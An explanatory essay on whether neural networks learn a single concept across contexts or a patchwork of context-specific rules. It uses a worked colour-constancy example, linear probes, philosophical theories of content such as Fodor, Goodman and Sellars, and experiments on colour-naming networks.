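# Do neural networks learn one concept across contexts, or a patchwork of context-specific classifiers?

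## One surface under two lamps: the question and its terms

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs on many examples with the desired outputs and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down a definition of "red", "cat" or "true". Trained networks still sort red things from other things, or true sentences from false ones, often very reliably, and researchers tend to describe them as having learned the concept.

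Whether that description is right depends on what happens inside the network when circumstances vary. The light that reaches a camera from a red cup changes between the kitchen and the garden, and some true sentences contain the word "not" while others don't. A network that copes with such variation may hold one concept and correct for the circumstances, or it may hold a separate rule for each kind of circumstance, with only a label in common. Philosophers argued over what makes many cases fall under one concept long before neural networks existed. For networks, the dispute can start from some arithmetic about lamps.

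Reduce light to two channels, a long-wave one (L, towards the red end of the spectrum) and a short-wave one (S, towards the blue). A surface sends back a certain share of the light in each channel, and this pair of shares is its reflectance. A lamp has a certain strength in each channel, and this pair is the illuminant. What reaches the eye or the camera is their product, channel by channel:

signal = illuminant × reflectance

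Surface A has a reflectance of (0.6, 0.3) and counts as red, while surface B has a reflectance of (0.4, 0.6) and does not. Under three lamps, they reflect the following signals.

| Surface and lamp | Signal (L, S) | Ratio L/S | Ratio divided by the lamp's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, white lamp (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.3) | 2 | 2 |
| B, white lamp | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A, blue lamp (0.5, 1.5) | (0.3, 0.45) | 0.67 | 2 |
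| B, blue lamp | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| A, yellow lamp (1.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.15) | 6 | 2 |
| B, yellow lamp | (0.6, 0.3) | 2 | 0.67 |

Under white light the ratio L/S separates the surfaces easily. Under the blue lamp A's ratio drops to 0.67, the same as B's under white, and A's signal is three-quarters as strong as B's was in both channels. Olkkonen and Ekroll (2016) explain in *Color Constancy and Contextual Effects on Color Appearance* that no surface colour has a unique signal, and that nobody can separate a surface's reflectance from the lamp's light without some assumption about surfaces and lamps. Colour constancy is the ability to judge that a surface has the same colour when the light falling on it changes. People have it in part, and vision scientists still disagree about whether people estimate the lamp's light at all.

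A classifier is a rule that decides whether a label applies to an input. A context is a condition that changes how an input should be read without changing the question. Here the context is the lamp, and the question is always whether the surface is red. Two different classifiers can both get the white and blue lamps right. The patchwork calls a surface red if the ratio exceeds 1 under white light or 1/3 under the blue lamp. Its two rules give opposite answers for a ratio of 0.67, which counts as red under the blue lamp but not under white light. The adjusting concept divides the signal's ratio by the lamp's own ratio and calls the surface red if the result exceeds 1. The blue lamp's ratio is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, so A's 0.67 becomes 2 again and B's 0.22 becomes 0.67.

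The two classifiers give the same answer for every possible surface under either lamp, not just for A and B, because dividing by 1/3 and comparing with 1 is the same test as comparing with 1/3. Testing with only those two lamps would therefore never reveal a difference.

The yellow lamp is new to both classifiers. Under it, B sends (0.6, 0.3), the same signal that A sends under white light. The adjusting concept divides the signal's ratio of 2 by the lamp's ratio of 3, gets 0.67 and returns "not red". The patchwork has no rule for yellow light. If it falls back on either its white-light rule or its blue-lamp rule, it wrongly returns "red".

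This test separates the adjusting concept from the patchwork less cleanly than it seems to. The adjusting concept has to estimate the yellow lamp's ratio, and if it used the white lamp's ratio by mistake, it would make the same error as the patchwork. An error in a new context may therefore come from a bad estimate of the context. Adding the rule "or exceeds 3 under yellow" also makes the patchwork agree with the adjusting concept again, until someone introduces a fourth lamp. If a formula computes the thresholds from the lamp, the patchwork has become the adjusting concept. The difference is whether one procedure or a list of rules generates the answers across contexts.

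Machine-learning researchers had described both designs by 1993, when Turney, in *Exploiting Context When Learning to Classify*, compared strategies for handling measurements whose meaning changes with circumstances. "Contextual normalization" corrects the measurements for the context and then applies one classifier. "Contextual classifier selection" uses the context to pick one of several specialised classifiers. The lamp fits Turney's definition of a contextual feature, which does not help predict the class by itself but improves the prediction when combined with other features. Turney tested normalization on faults in an aircraft engine, training on data from warm weather and testing on cold, then the reverse. A classifier that compares new cases with stored ones averaged 42% correct without the contextual correction and 55% with it. Turney did not test classifier selection on the same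 data, so the gain is evidence that a correction helps in unfamiliar weather but does not show how a patchwork would have done there.

### Reading and changing a network's internal state

We can see both lamp classifiers directly, but in a trained network we see only a great many numbers. For any one input, each unit in a layer takes on a value, and the list of those values is the layer's activation. Researchers mostly study the whole list rather than one unit at a time because, as *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) explains, some units track recognisable things but many others match nothing anyone can name. In a feedforward network, where each layer feeds the next, the activation at one layer determines everything that follows, so it must contain whatever the network uses later.

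A direction is a fixed set of multipliers, one for each of those numbers, and the sum of the products is a reading. Suppose a layer held four values, the logarithms of L and S in the signal and of L and S in the lamp. The multipliers (1, −1, −1, 1) would give the logarithm of the corrected ratio, since logarithms turn division into subtraction. A's reading is 0.69 under all three lamps and B's is −0.41, with the boundary at zero, so the adjusting concept is a single direction in this layer. The multipliers (1, −1, 0, 0) leave out the lamp values, so the readings for both surfaces change with the light.

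Researchers seldom know the right multipliers in advance, so they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives activations with their correct labels and finds the direction that best separates them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical form. They subtract the average activation μ from each activation h and fit a vector w so that

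p(label = 1) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out high for positive cases and low for negative ones. The vector w is the direction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers, because a probe has trainable parameters of its own but never alters the network it measures. A high score shows that the information is present in an easily usable form. Whether training put it there is another matter: in a small digit-recognition network that had not yet had any training, Alain and Bengio found that the random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

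A transfer test trains a probe in some contexts and scores it in others, for instance training under white light and testing under yellow. The score needs a baseline because the probe may rely on a surface cue that both contexts share. For sentences, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a baseline classifier that has access only to the wording, not to a language model's activations. In one transfer between sets of true and false statements, that classifier was right half the time, no better than chance, while published probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99.

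The usual score for ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly picked positive case gets a higher reading than a randomly picked negative one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, chance scores 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking scores 0. When Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", it scored close to 0 on negated statements in some early layers of a Llama language model, because it consistently ranked false statements above true ones.

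AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can fail to reveal a threshold that moves with the context. The direction that does not correct for the lamp places A above B under each lamp, so its AUROC is 1 under white, blue and yellow separately, although no single cut-off works for all three. Pooling the six cases lowers its AUROC to 0.78, but the direction that corrects for the lamp still scores 1.

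A probe only reads a network's activations, while an intervention changes them as the network runs to find out what they cause. Researchers call the intervention steering if it pushes the activations along a chosen direction. If an experimenter divides the adjusting concept's corrected ratio by three just before the final comparison, A's ratio falls from 2 to 0.67, and the answer for A is no longer "red" under any lamp. In the patchwork, dividing the number that enters the white-light rule by three removes the answer "red" for A under white light but not under blue.

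### Adjustment and revision

Dividing by the lamp's ratio is an adjustment, a correction the network makes while running, without changing its weights. A revision is a lasting change to the concept through learning. If there is one concept, a revision should show in every context that uses it.

A third surface, C, has a reflectance of (0.6, 0.5). Its ratio under white light is 1.2, so both classifiers label it red. A trainer working only under white light then teaches both classifiers that C is not red, which raises their threshold for white from 1 to 1.5. Under the blue lamp, C reflects (0.3, 0.75), a ratio of 0.4. The adjusting concept divides this by 1/3 and gets 1.2, which is below the new threshold, so it returns "not red". The patchwork's blue-lamp threshold is still 1/3, which 0.4 exceeds, so it returns "red". Before this training, the two classifiers agreed on every surface under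 both lamps, but now they disagree about C under the blue lamp.

A language model's internal state can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3, a Google model, to find a direction in its representations that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the assistant gives inverted answers. After this exchange, the probe classified non-factual answers as factual and factual answers as non-factual. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction tracked the answer the situation called for, which in ordinary conversation is the factual one. They also fitted another direction that still separated the answers correctly on opposite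 day. Even that direction inverted during some longer role-play conversations, though only for questions about the conversation's topic.

### Four senses of "the same concept"

The claim that a network uses the same concept under two lamps can mean at least four things, and each has its own test.

| Sense | What has to hold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | The network classifies each surface alike under both lamps | Compare the outputs |
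| Same code | One direction carries the property under both lamps | Train a probe under one lamp, score it under the other |
| Same mechanism | The same parts of the network produce the answer under both lamps | Intervene on those parts under each lamp |
| Change that carries over | A lesson learned under one lamp alters the answers under the other | Train further under one lamp, test under the other |

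Identical answers under familiar lamps leave the other three questions open. For the code, the reason is algebraic. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses a two-layer linear network whose output is W₂W₁x and whose hidden activation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because the two Qs cancel, but it can rotate, stretch or shear the hidden activation. Braun and colleagues even found weights that solved the task while arranging the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant. Networks that must tolerate random disturbance of their weights have less freedom, because they need a code that reflects the task. Requiring good performance on new inputs does not limit the code in this way.

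That result compares one network with another, but the same freedom could exist across contexts within one network. Suppose a network stores the corrected logarithm unchanged under white light but with its sign flipped under blue, and a later layer flips it back. The network's answers would all be correct, yet a probe trained under white light would score an AUROC of 0 under blue.

How much the code must share depends on how similarity is defined. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats two representations as fully similar when they agree on the task of reconstructing the entire input, which guarantees agreement on every task that the input determines. Agreement on a single task guarantees much less, since two models can discard different details that the task does not require. One network might discard information about the lamp after correcting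 for its light while another keeps it, and both would name the colour correctly.

A shared code doesn't settle the mechanism either, because a probe can find a direction that the network never uses. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tested these properties separately in vision networks, using 18 classes of synthetic images that differed in layout, shape and stroke. The networks did well on tests of whether they labelled images correctly and whether one readout recognised a property across different classes. They failed the causal test, which requires that deleting a property such as "horizontal" from the activations ruins the labels that depend on it and leaves the others unaffected. The deletion method removed a single linear direction in those experiments, which may explain some of the failure.

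Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, illustrate how a change can fail to carry over with the example of a network that does arithmetic with one set of parts for calculus and another for physics. If it learned a better way to add while doing calculus, it would never use that method in physics. The paper's evidence comes from two small networks that draw the same skull. Visitors to a website bred the first by repeatedly choosing images they liked, and the skull's left-right symmetry appears in its early layers and persists. Ordinary training fitted the second to the finished picture. In that network, the symmetry emerges only at the output, and changing a single weight distorts the drawing.

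Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how such a difference affects further learning. They built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so that one weight can set the slope on both sides of zero, and compared it with networks that had learned the same function by ordinary training. They then trained all the networks on positive numbers only, moving to a shallower slope and back twenty times. On negative numbers, the hand-built network degraded slightly and the others much faster. But this advantage depended on changing the slope in small steps. With a single large jump, the hand-built network forgot too, and with a saw-tooth wave as the new target, it had no advantage. So when training in one context fails to carry over to another, that is weaker evidence of a patchwork than it seems,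 because the network may have had a single concept that the new training split.

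## What makes many cases fall under one concept

Philosophers of mind encountered the patchwork problem long before anyone trained a neural network. To explain how a thought can be about horses, many of them proposed that a symbol in the mind means "horse" because horses cause it. But on a dark night, a cow can cause the same symbol. Most people would say that the observer has mistaken a cow for a horse. Yet if a symbol means whatever causes it, this one means "horse or cow-on-a-dark-night", and the observer has made no mistake. As Boghossian explains in *Naturalizing Content*, the simple causal formula makes error impossible, because everything that can cause the symbol is part of what it means. This difficulty is called the disjunction problem, after the term for a list joined by "or", and the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984.

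The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes Fodor's objection to solving this problem by counting only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view. Even if the symbol means "horse" in good light, this restriction alone doesn't prevent it from meaning "horse or cow" in bad light. The lamp patchwork has this structure, since its one label goes with one rule under white light and another under the blue lamp.

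Fred Dretske proposed instead that a period of learning fixes a symbol's meaning, so that it is an error if something outside that meaning sets off the symbol afterwards. Fodor answered that a pupil who calls a fox a dog the day after the lessons end would have done the same the day before, if shown a fox. What the pupil learned therefore fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog". Dretske can't appeal to what the teacher meant, because his theory is supposed to explain meaning without presupposing it. Similarly, if a network is trained only under white and blue lamps, its training doesn't determine what its label means under yellow ones.

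### Which links depend on which

Fodor's own solution compares the causal links with one another. Cows on dark nights set off the horse symbol only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too, whereas an observer who learned to recognise cows in the dark would go on responding to horses. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. A symbol S means P if three conditions hold:

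1. It is a law that Ps cause S.
2. Anything else that causes S does so only because Ps do, and the reverse is not true.
3. The dependence holds at a given moment, not merely as a matter of history.

The third condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dog. The dog salivates at a bell only because food once made it salivate, and its salivation doesn't mean "food".

These conditions give a sensible result for at least one mistake about colour. Suppose a network has a "red" unit and mistakes the yellow lamp for the white one. Surface B under the yellow lamp then activates the unit, because it produces the same signal as surface A under the white lamp. If the unit stopped responding to A under white light, it would also stop responding to B under yellow light. But a better estimate of the lamp would remove only the response to B. Because the response to B depends on the response to A and not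 the reverse, it counts as an error.

Without any information about the lamp, the result changes because A under white and B under yellow are the same input, so neither link can break without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with jade, a name people gave to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, before anyone could tell them apart. Each mineral's link to the symbol depended on the other's, so under Fodor's conditions the symbol could not mean either mineral. It could not mean "jade" either, because that link would also have broken if either of the others had.

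Another objection applies more directly to patchworks. Dogs produce many different patterns on the retina and in the ear. Any one of these patterns could lose its link to the dog symbol without affecting the other links, so there may be no basic link that all the others depend on. In the lamp patchwork, the white-light rule could fail while the blue-lamp rule kept working. On Fodor's conditions, the patchwork's "red" might therefore have no meaning, even though the patchwork classifies every surface correctly under both lamps. The adjusting concept does have a common link, because every red surface triggers the label through the corrected ratio. But then, on Fodor's conditions, the label means the corrected ratio, which is a quantity inside the network.

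Fodor replied to this kind of objection, in a passage Boghossian quotes, that almost any glimpse or sound can lead a suitably informed observer to think of a cow. The list of such stimuli is endless, and Fodor held that a simple symbol cannot mean an endless list. In the lamp example, this reply works only if the range of lamps is open-ended. Surface A's signal ratio is always twice the lamp's ratio, so a suitable lamp can give the surface any signal ratio, and no finite list covers the signals that red surfaces might send. If there are only two lamps, two rules cover all the signals.

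Boghossian doubts that asymmetric dependence solves the original problem. He argues that it still requires a possible situation in which only horses set off the horse symbol, and that nobody can specify one without already using facts about meaning. In any situation where horses set off the symbol, so would anything the observer could never tell from a horse. His example is a substance that differs from water only under gravity so strong that no human could survive to measure the difference. People would call it "water", yet it seems wrong to say that the word means both. So Fodor's conditions probably don't explain what gives a symbol its meaning. But testing for asymmetric dependence is still useful in networks, where an experimenter can actually break one link and see which others fail.

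### Any classifier can be written with "or"

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) why the word "or" does not by itself explain the trouble with a patchwork. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

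To an English speaker, "grue" is clearly a disjunction that mentions a date. Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to things examined before the date that are blue and to other things that are green. Someone who grew up with these two words would find "green" the odd one, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

Similarly, we can define a surface as "rud" if it is red and the lamp is white or blue, or if it is not red and the lamp is any other color. Every example under the white and blue lamps fits "red" and "rud" equally well. Under the yellow lamp, A is red but not rud, and B is rud but not red. If we start with "rud" instead, we need an "or" and a list of lamps to define "red". We can also give a single name to any list of rules. The form of a description therefore can't show whether a network has one concept or several.

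The same problem arises when researchers try to identify a concept from examples. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that a unit that responds to pictures of planes may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Some units respond to things that seem to have nothing in common, such as cats and cars, and naming the union of the two would not make it a useful category. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, describes a similar objection from the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze. If ignoring differences were enough to form a concept, cherries and raw meat would fall under one concept, "red juicy food".

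Goodman's own answer was that people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and none with "grue". That may explain which words people should trust, but it explains little about the inside of a network. A network's own operations limit which descriptions of it matter, and those operations stay the same whatever vocabulary we use to describe them. Each layer takes weighted sums of the values it receives, so the next layer can easily use a property that lies along one direction.

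### The tie shop

A patchwork can also develop into a single concept, as Wilfrid Sellars described in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). John works in a necktie shop and has only ever seen things in standard conditions. He calls ties green, blue or purple, and everyone agrees with him. Then the shop gets electric light. John shows a friend a tie he calls green, but when the friend takes it out into daylight, it is blue. John at first wonders whether electric light changes the colour of ties, but he accepts that a tie doesn't change colour just because someone takes it outside.

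John then learns not to call the tie "green" in the shop. He says "blue" instead, which he infers from what he is inclined to say and what he knows about the light. Later he learns to say that the tie looks green. For Sellars, this report expresses John's inclination to call the tie green without endorsing the claim that it is green, so nobody could learn what looking green is before learning what being green is.

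The story contains both of the lamp classifiers. When John first learns to say "blue" of the ties that look green to him under the new bulbs, he may only have added a rule for one kind of light. He goes further when he separates a thing's colour from how it looks in a given light, a distinction that applies to red and purple as well as green, and to candles as well as electric bulbs. This would revise his concept, and the evidence would be how he behaves under a kind of light nobody has taught him about. He might still get the colour wrong there because he doesn't know what that light does, but he would know that he had to find out.

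### Patchworks that work well

Some useful concepts never reach that stage. Mark Wilson's *Wandering Significance* (2006) uses hardness as an example. People judge whether a material is hard by scratching it, pressing a point into it, squeezing it or rapping on it, and they switch tests to suit the material without noticing. The tests do not all measure the same property, so a material can do well on one and badly on another. Operationalism holds that measurement gives scientific terms their meaning, and an extreme form of it would imply a separate concept of hardness for each test. Wilson held instead that one word can cover a set of local patches, each reliable in its own area.

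*A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts* (Haueis, 2021) defends patchwork concepts against philosophers who would replace them with several separate terms. Its examples include hardness in materials science and homology, the sameness of body parts across species. Haueis characterises each patch by a scale, a technique, a domain of objects and a target property, and considers a patchwork legitimate partly because each patch's technique gives reliable results. On this view, a network that used a separate rule for each lamp might have a legitimate concept of red, as long as each rule was reliable under its own lamp.

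Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance offers another defence. Football and Tetris are both games, though there may be no feature that all games share. Otsuka explains that each game resembles others in the group, and together they form a cluster. But resemblance depends on what one measures. A common measure of the distance between two things is a weighted sum of their differences on each dimension. If the dimensions are the two signals, weighted equally, A under white and B under yellow are 0 apart, while A under white and A under blue are 0.45 apart. If the only dimension is the corrected ratio, the distance between A under one lamp and A under any other is 0. Someone therefore has to choose the dimensions before using family resemblance to decide whether the patches belong together, and how to choose them was the original problem.

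Reliability in each patch also doesn't show how the patches relate. In *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping*, Novick and Haueis (2021) ask when a patchwork becomes too complex, since using one word in several ways invites equivocation. An engineer who scratches one sample and dents another cannot compare the results without a rule that connects the two tests. According to *Patchworks and operations*, a shared general strategy of reasoning can connect patches, and it also guides people who want to extend the concept to a new domain.

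The lamp patchwork has no such rule, but it is easy to add one that sets the blue-lamp threshold to a third of the white-light threshold. When the lesson about surface C raises the white-light threshold to 1.5, this rule raises the blue-lamp threshold to 0.5. C's ratio of 0.4 is below that, so the patchwork correctly returns "not red" under both lamps. A patchwork with good rules for moving between patches can therefore do much of what a single concept does. Without such rules, it can be right in every patch and still fail to apply what it learned in one patch to another.

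### What researchers have asked of networks

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, turns some of this philosophy into two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept the network has learned. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. A part that represented addition, for example, would be active whenever the network added, and the network could no longer solve familiar sums without it. Freiesleben concludes that single units seldom meet both conditions. Many of the units researchers have matched with human concepts respond only weakly to those concepts and don't play the concepts' role in predictions.

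But these conditions don't rule out a patchwork. Freiesleben allows a part to be composed of many smaller parts, so the white-light rule and the blue-lamp rule could together count as one part. That part would be active for red surfaces under both lamps, and a network that lost it could no longer name red at all. Distinguishing one concept from a list of rules requires a further condition on how the smaller parts work together.

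Lovering and Pavlick started from a more demanding theory, Fodor's from 1998, which sets five conditions on concepts: they act as causes in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they combine to form thoughts and other concepts, people learn many of them, and different people can share the same one. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, which nobody disputes for networks, and turned most of the other conditions into four tests. They ran these tests on five vision networks, using the synthetic images described earlier.

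| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The right visual features determine the label | About 98% correct |
| Types | One readout recognises a property in classes it was not trained on | About 75% correct after training on the fewest classes, and better after more |
| Modularity | Deleting one property leaves the others readable | Largely passed |
| Causality | Deleting a property ruins the labels that depend on it | All five networks failed |

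To test grounding, Lovering and Pavlick also made the task harder by giving each class its own colour in 99% of the training images. When the colours no longer matched the classes, the networks pretrained on other images still chose the right label about 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance.

The important result is the failure on causality. After Lovering and Pavlick deleted the layout from the activations, the networks still told layouts apart far better than chance. One explanation they consider is that a network represents "oval and horizontal" as a separate item, alongside "oval" and "horizontal", and takes the label from the combined item. If so, the network would label images using a set of class-specific items, and the shared properties that the readouts found would play no part. They looked for signs of this by comparing the mistakes at each layer. Readouts for the separate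 properties and readouts for the whole class made mistakes at similar rates but, until the final layer, mostly on different images. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, because both kinds of readout may have been guessing. The deletion method may also have missed some of the layout information.

Even when networks pass, the result is weaker evidence about lamps than it appears. A horizontal row looks horizontal whether it consists of ovals or rectangles, so a network can read the layout the same way for both shapes. A change of lamp, by contrast, changes how the network should read a signal. A network could therefore pass the test of types without being able to correct for anything.

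Another definition of the patchwork comes from the philosophy of science. Ioannis Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" if it merely joins independent claims, so that evidence for one lends no support to the others. Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, applies the word to networks whose responses to different inputs are each supported only by their own training data. Such a network is like a student who has memorised that 7 + 5 = 12 but hasn't learned to carry, a procedure that would also work for 8 + 5. Freeborn also argues that training produces disconnected responses by default, but the definition doesn't depend on that claim.

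"Grue" is a problem for this definition too. To most people, "emeralds are green before the date and blue after it" joins two unconnected claims, but a native speaker of Goodman's language would say that every grue emerald supports the whole statement. Which evidence supports which claim again seems to depend on the vocabulary. With a neural network, however, researchers can train on the first case and measure how that affects the second.

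### Three criteria that survive "grue"

This gives three criteria for a single concept, each concerning what a network does rather than how anyone describes it. The simplest is a *shared vehicle*, meaning that the same part of the network should do the sorting in every context. A shared output is not enough to meet this criterion, because both lamp classifiers end in a single output labelled "red", and switching it off stops either classifier from calling any surface red under any lamp. But the patchwork's output receives only a yes or a no from each rule. Surfaces A and C both reach it as the same "yes", so no change to the output can make C "not red" while A stays "red".

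A better test is to move the boundary. In the adjusting concept, if we multiply the corrected ratio by 0.8 just before comparing it with 1, A's ratio falls from 2 to 1.6, so A is still classified as red. C's ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.96, so C is no longer classified as red under either lamp. In the patchwork, the same change to the ratio used in the white-light rule makes C "not red" only under white light. C is still classified as red under blue light because its ratio there, 0.4, exceeds that rule's threshold of 1/3.

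The second criterion, which Votsis's idea suggests, is that *evidence in one case bears on the others*. The lesson about C tested this with a finished piece of retraining, but retraining can itself split a concept. Calculus gives a gentler measure. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. After one very small step of training on case a, the score f for case b changes in proportion to

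Σᵢ (∂f(a)/∂wᵢ) × (∂f(b)/∂wᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the weights wᵢ. Each term is large only if the same weight affects both scores. Let the adjusting concept's score be log(signal ratio) − log(lamp ratio) − t, where the threshold t is the only trainable weight. Raising t lowers the score equally under both lamps, so each derivative is −1 and the sum is 1. The patchwork has a separate threshold for each lamp. The white-light threshold has no effect on the score under blue, nor the blue-lamp threshold on the score under white, so the sum is 0. A different choice of weights could change these numbers, but the network's design fixes which weights the training adjusts, and no describer can alter that by coining a word.

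A concept can meet both of these criteria and still be the wrong one. For example, a network could compute the same score as the adjusting concept but reverse the score's sign under any lamp other than white or blue. It would use one comparison to sort surfaces by whether they are rud, and a lesson under white light would change its answers under yellow light, although in the opposite direction. Its concept would be unified, but it wouldn't be the concept of red. The third criterion, *extension to new cases*, therefore has to compare the network's answers with the facts about the surfaces. Under yellow light, the rud network gets both A and B wrong, while the adjusting concept gets them right if it estimates the lamp correctly.

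A patchwork with enough patches can do well on this last criterion. Suppose it also has the yellow-lamp rule, "red if the ratio exceeds 3", and meets a new lamp with strengths (1.2, 0.3), a ratio of 4. It has no rule for this lamp, so it uses the rule for the nearest one, the yellow lamp. A's signal ratio is 8 and B's is 2.67, so it labels both correctly. But it mislabels a surface D with reflectance (0.4, 0.5), a ratio of 0.8. D's signal ratio is 3.2, which is red under the yellow-lamp rule, while the adjusting concept divides by 4, gets 0.8 and returns "not red". Training on more lamps would narrow the range of surfaces on which the two classifiers disagree, so a test of extension has to use surfaces close to the boundary, or lamps far from any in the training set.

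## Colour constancy in trained networks

Three features of a scene help people separate the colour of a surface from the colour of the light, and *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) reviews the evidence for each. The first is the local surround, because an object's contrast with its immediate surroundings changes little when the light changes. The second is the brightest region, which is often white, so a tint there probably comes from the light. The third is the scene's average colour. If the surfaces average out to grey, a tint in the average must come from the light. People combine these cues, but they usually correct for the light only partially.

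People reliably identify the colours of objects, yet when experimenters ask them about the colour of the light, their answers are variable and often wrong. This suggests that they may not use the cues to work out the lamp's colour and then discount it. The visual system may instead compare surfaces with one another. If surface A from the lamp example lies next to surface B, it reflects 1.5 times as much long-wave light as B and half as much short-wave light. These ratios are the same under the white, blue and yellow lamps, because the lamp's strength in each band multiplies the light from both surfaces and cancels out.

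Using ratios between neighbours, one procedure can correct for every lamp without computing the lamp's colour, although determining A's colour also requires some assumption about B or the whole scene. An adjusting concept therefore need not contain an explicit estimate of the light, so failing to find one inside a network does not show that the network is a patchwork.

### Naming 1,600 surfaces under 279 lights

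Most neural networks for colour constancy had estimated the colour of the light to correct a photograph. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, instead trained networks to name the colour of a surface. They made the images with software that simulates how light of each wavelength travels around a room. Each image showed an object floating at a random position in a room with six coloured patches on the back wall. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and one of 1,600 surface colours from the Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples arranged by hue, lightness and colourfulness. The light was one of 279 natural illuminants, of which 43 were standard daylights and 236 were measured in forests. Pairing every colour with every light gave 446,400 images. Any shape could appear in any colour, so the networks could not infer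 an object's colour from its shape.

The lamps varied enough in colour to make the task hard. ΔE measures the difference between two colours, and people can just notice a ΔE of about 2.3. Neighbouring chips were typically 7.3 units apart, while the lamp colours had a standard deviation of 8.55. Changing the lamp could easily shift a chip's colour by more than the gap between neighbouring chips, so a network that didn't account for the lighting would often identify the wrong chip.

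The network that Flachot and colleagues studied most closely has three convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, followed by two layers in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. They trained ten copies, called DeepCC, under the varying light, and another ten, called Deep65, on the same number of images under a single standard daylight, D65. They then tested both on new shapes, DeepCC under 28 lamps not used in training and Deep65 under D65. DeepCC chose exactly the right chip 76% of the time and Deep65 did so 86% of the time, compared with 0.06% for guessing.

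They then made four new lamps, coloured yellow, blue, green and red, each 10 units away from neutral. Daylight varies between yellow and blue, so the training lamps covered that range well. The green and red lamps were less familiar, with the nearest training lamp 4.45 units from the green one and 7.9 from the red. For a typical surface colour, DeepCC still chose the exact chip in 75 to 80% of images. Deep65's median score was zero, because it had learned a rule for only one lamp.

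Accuracy treats a near miss and a wild guess alike, so Flachot and colleagues also used a constancy index:

index = 1 − (error in the chosen colour) / (shift that the lamp causes)

The index is 1 for the correct chip and close to 0 for the chip a network would choose with no correction. A negative value means the error exceeds the whole shift. DeepCC averaged 0.86 under the yellow lamp and 0.64 under the red one. Experiments on people rarely give values much above 0.83, and Flachot and colleagues call DeepCC's overall performance better than human. That comparison favours the networks, because every image showed the same room with the same walls, whereas people show colour constancy in rooms they have never entered.

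### Taking the cues away

To find out what the networks relied on, Flachot and colleagues altered the room without retraining the networks. They removed the coloured patches or gave them the colours they would have under neutral daylight. In the harshest test, they cut out the object lit by one of the four coloured lamps and pasted it into a room lit by neutral daylight. They also ran all the tests on other designs, including two ResNets, which have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. ResNet-50 is a large standard model, and ResCC is a small one that they built.

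| Scene | DeepCC | ResCC | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| No patches | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Patches in the wrong colours | 25% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Object in a wrongly lit room | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Median share of images in which the network chose exactly the right chip.)

In the wrongly lit room, DeepCC's median error was 11.4 units, almost the same as the 11.3 for Deep65, which was trained without coloured lamps. Nothing in the surroundings indicated a coloured lamp, so DeepCC, like Deep65, treated the tint as part of the surface's colour. People would fail here too, because the picture contains no usable evidence of the lamp that lit the object. The result shows that DeepCC uses the surroundings to correct for the lamp's colour.

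The networks differed in which surroundings they used. DeepCC relied on the patches, but the ResNets barely used them. The ten copies of DeepCC also differed from one another. When the experimenters masked only the red patch, one copy's accuracy fell by 22% and another's by 2.3%, although both had the same design and training images.

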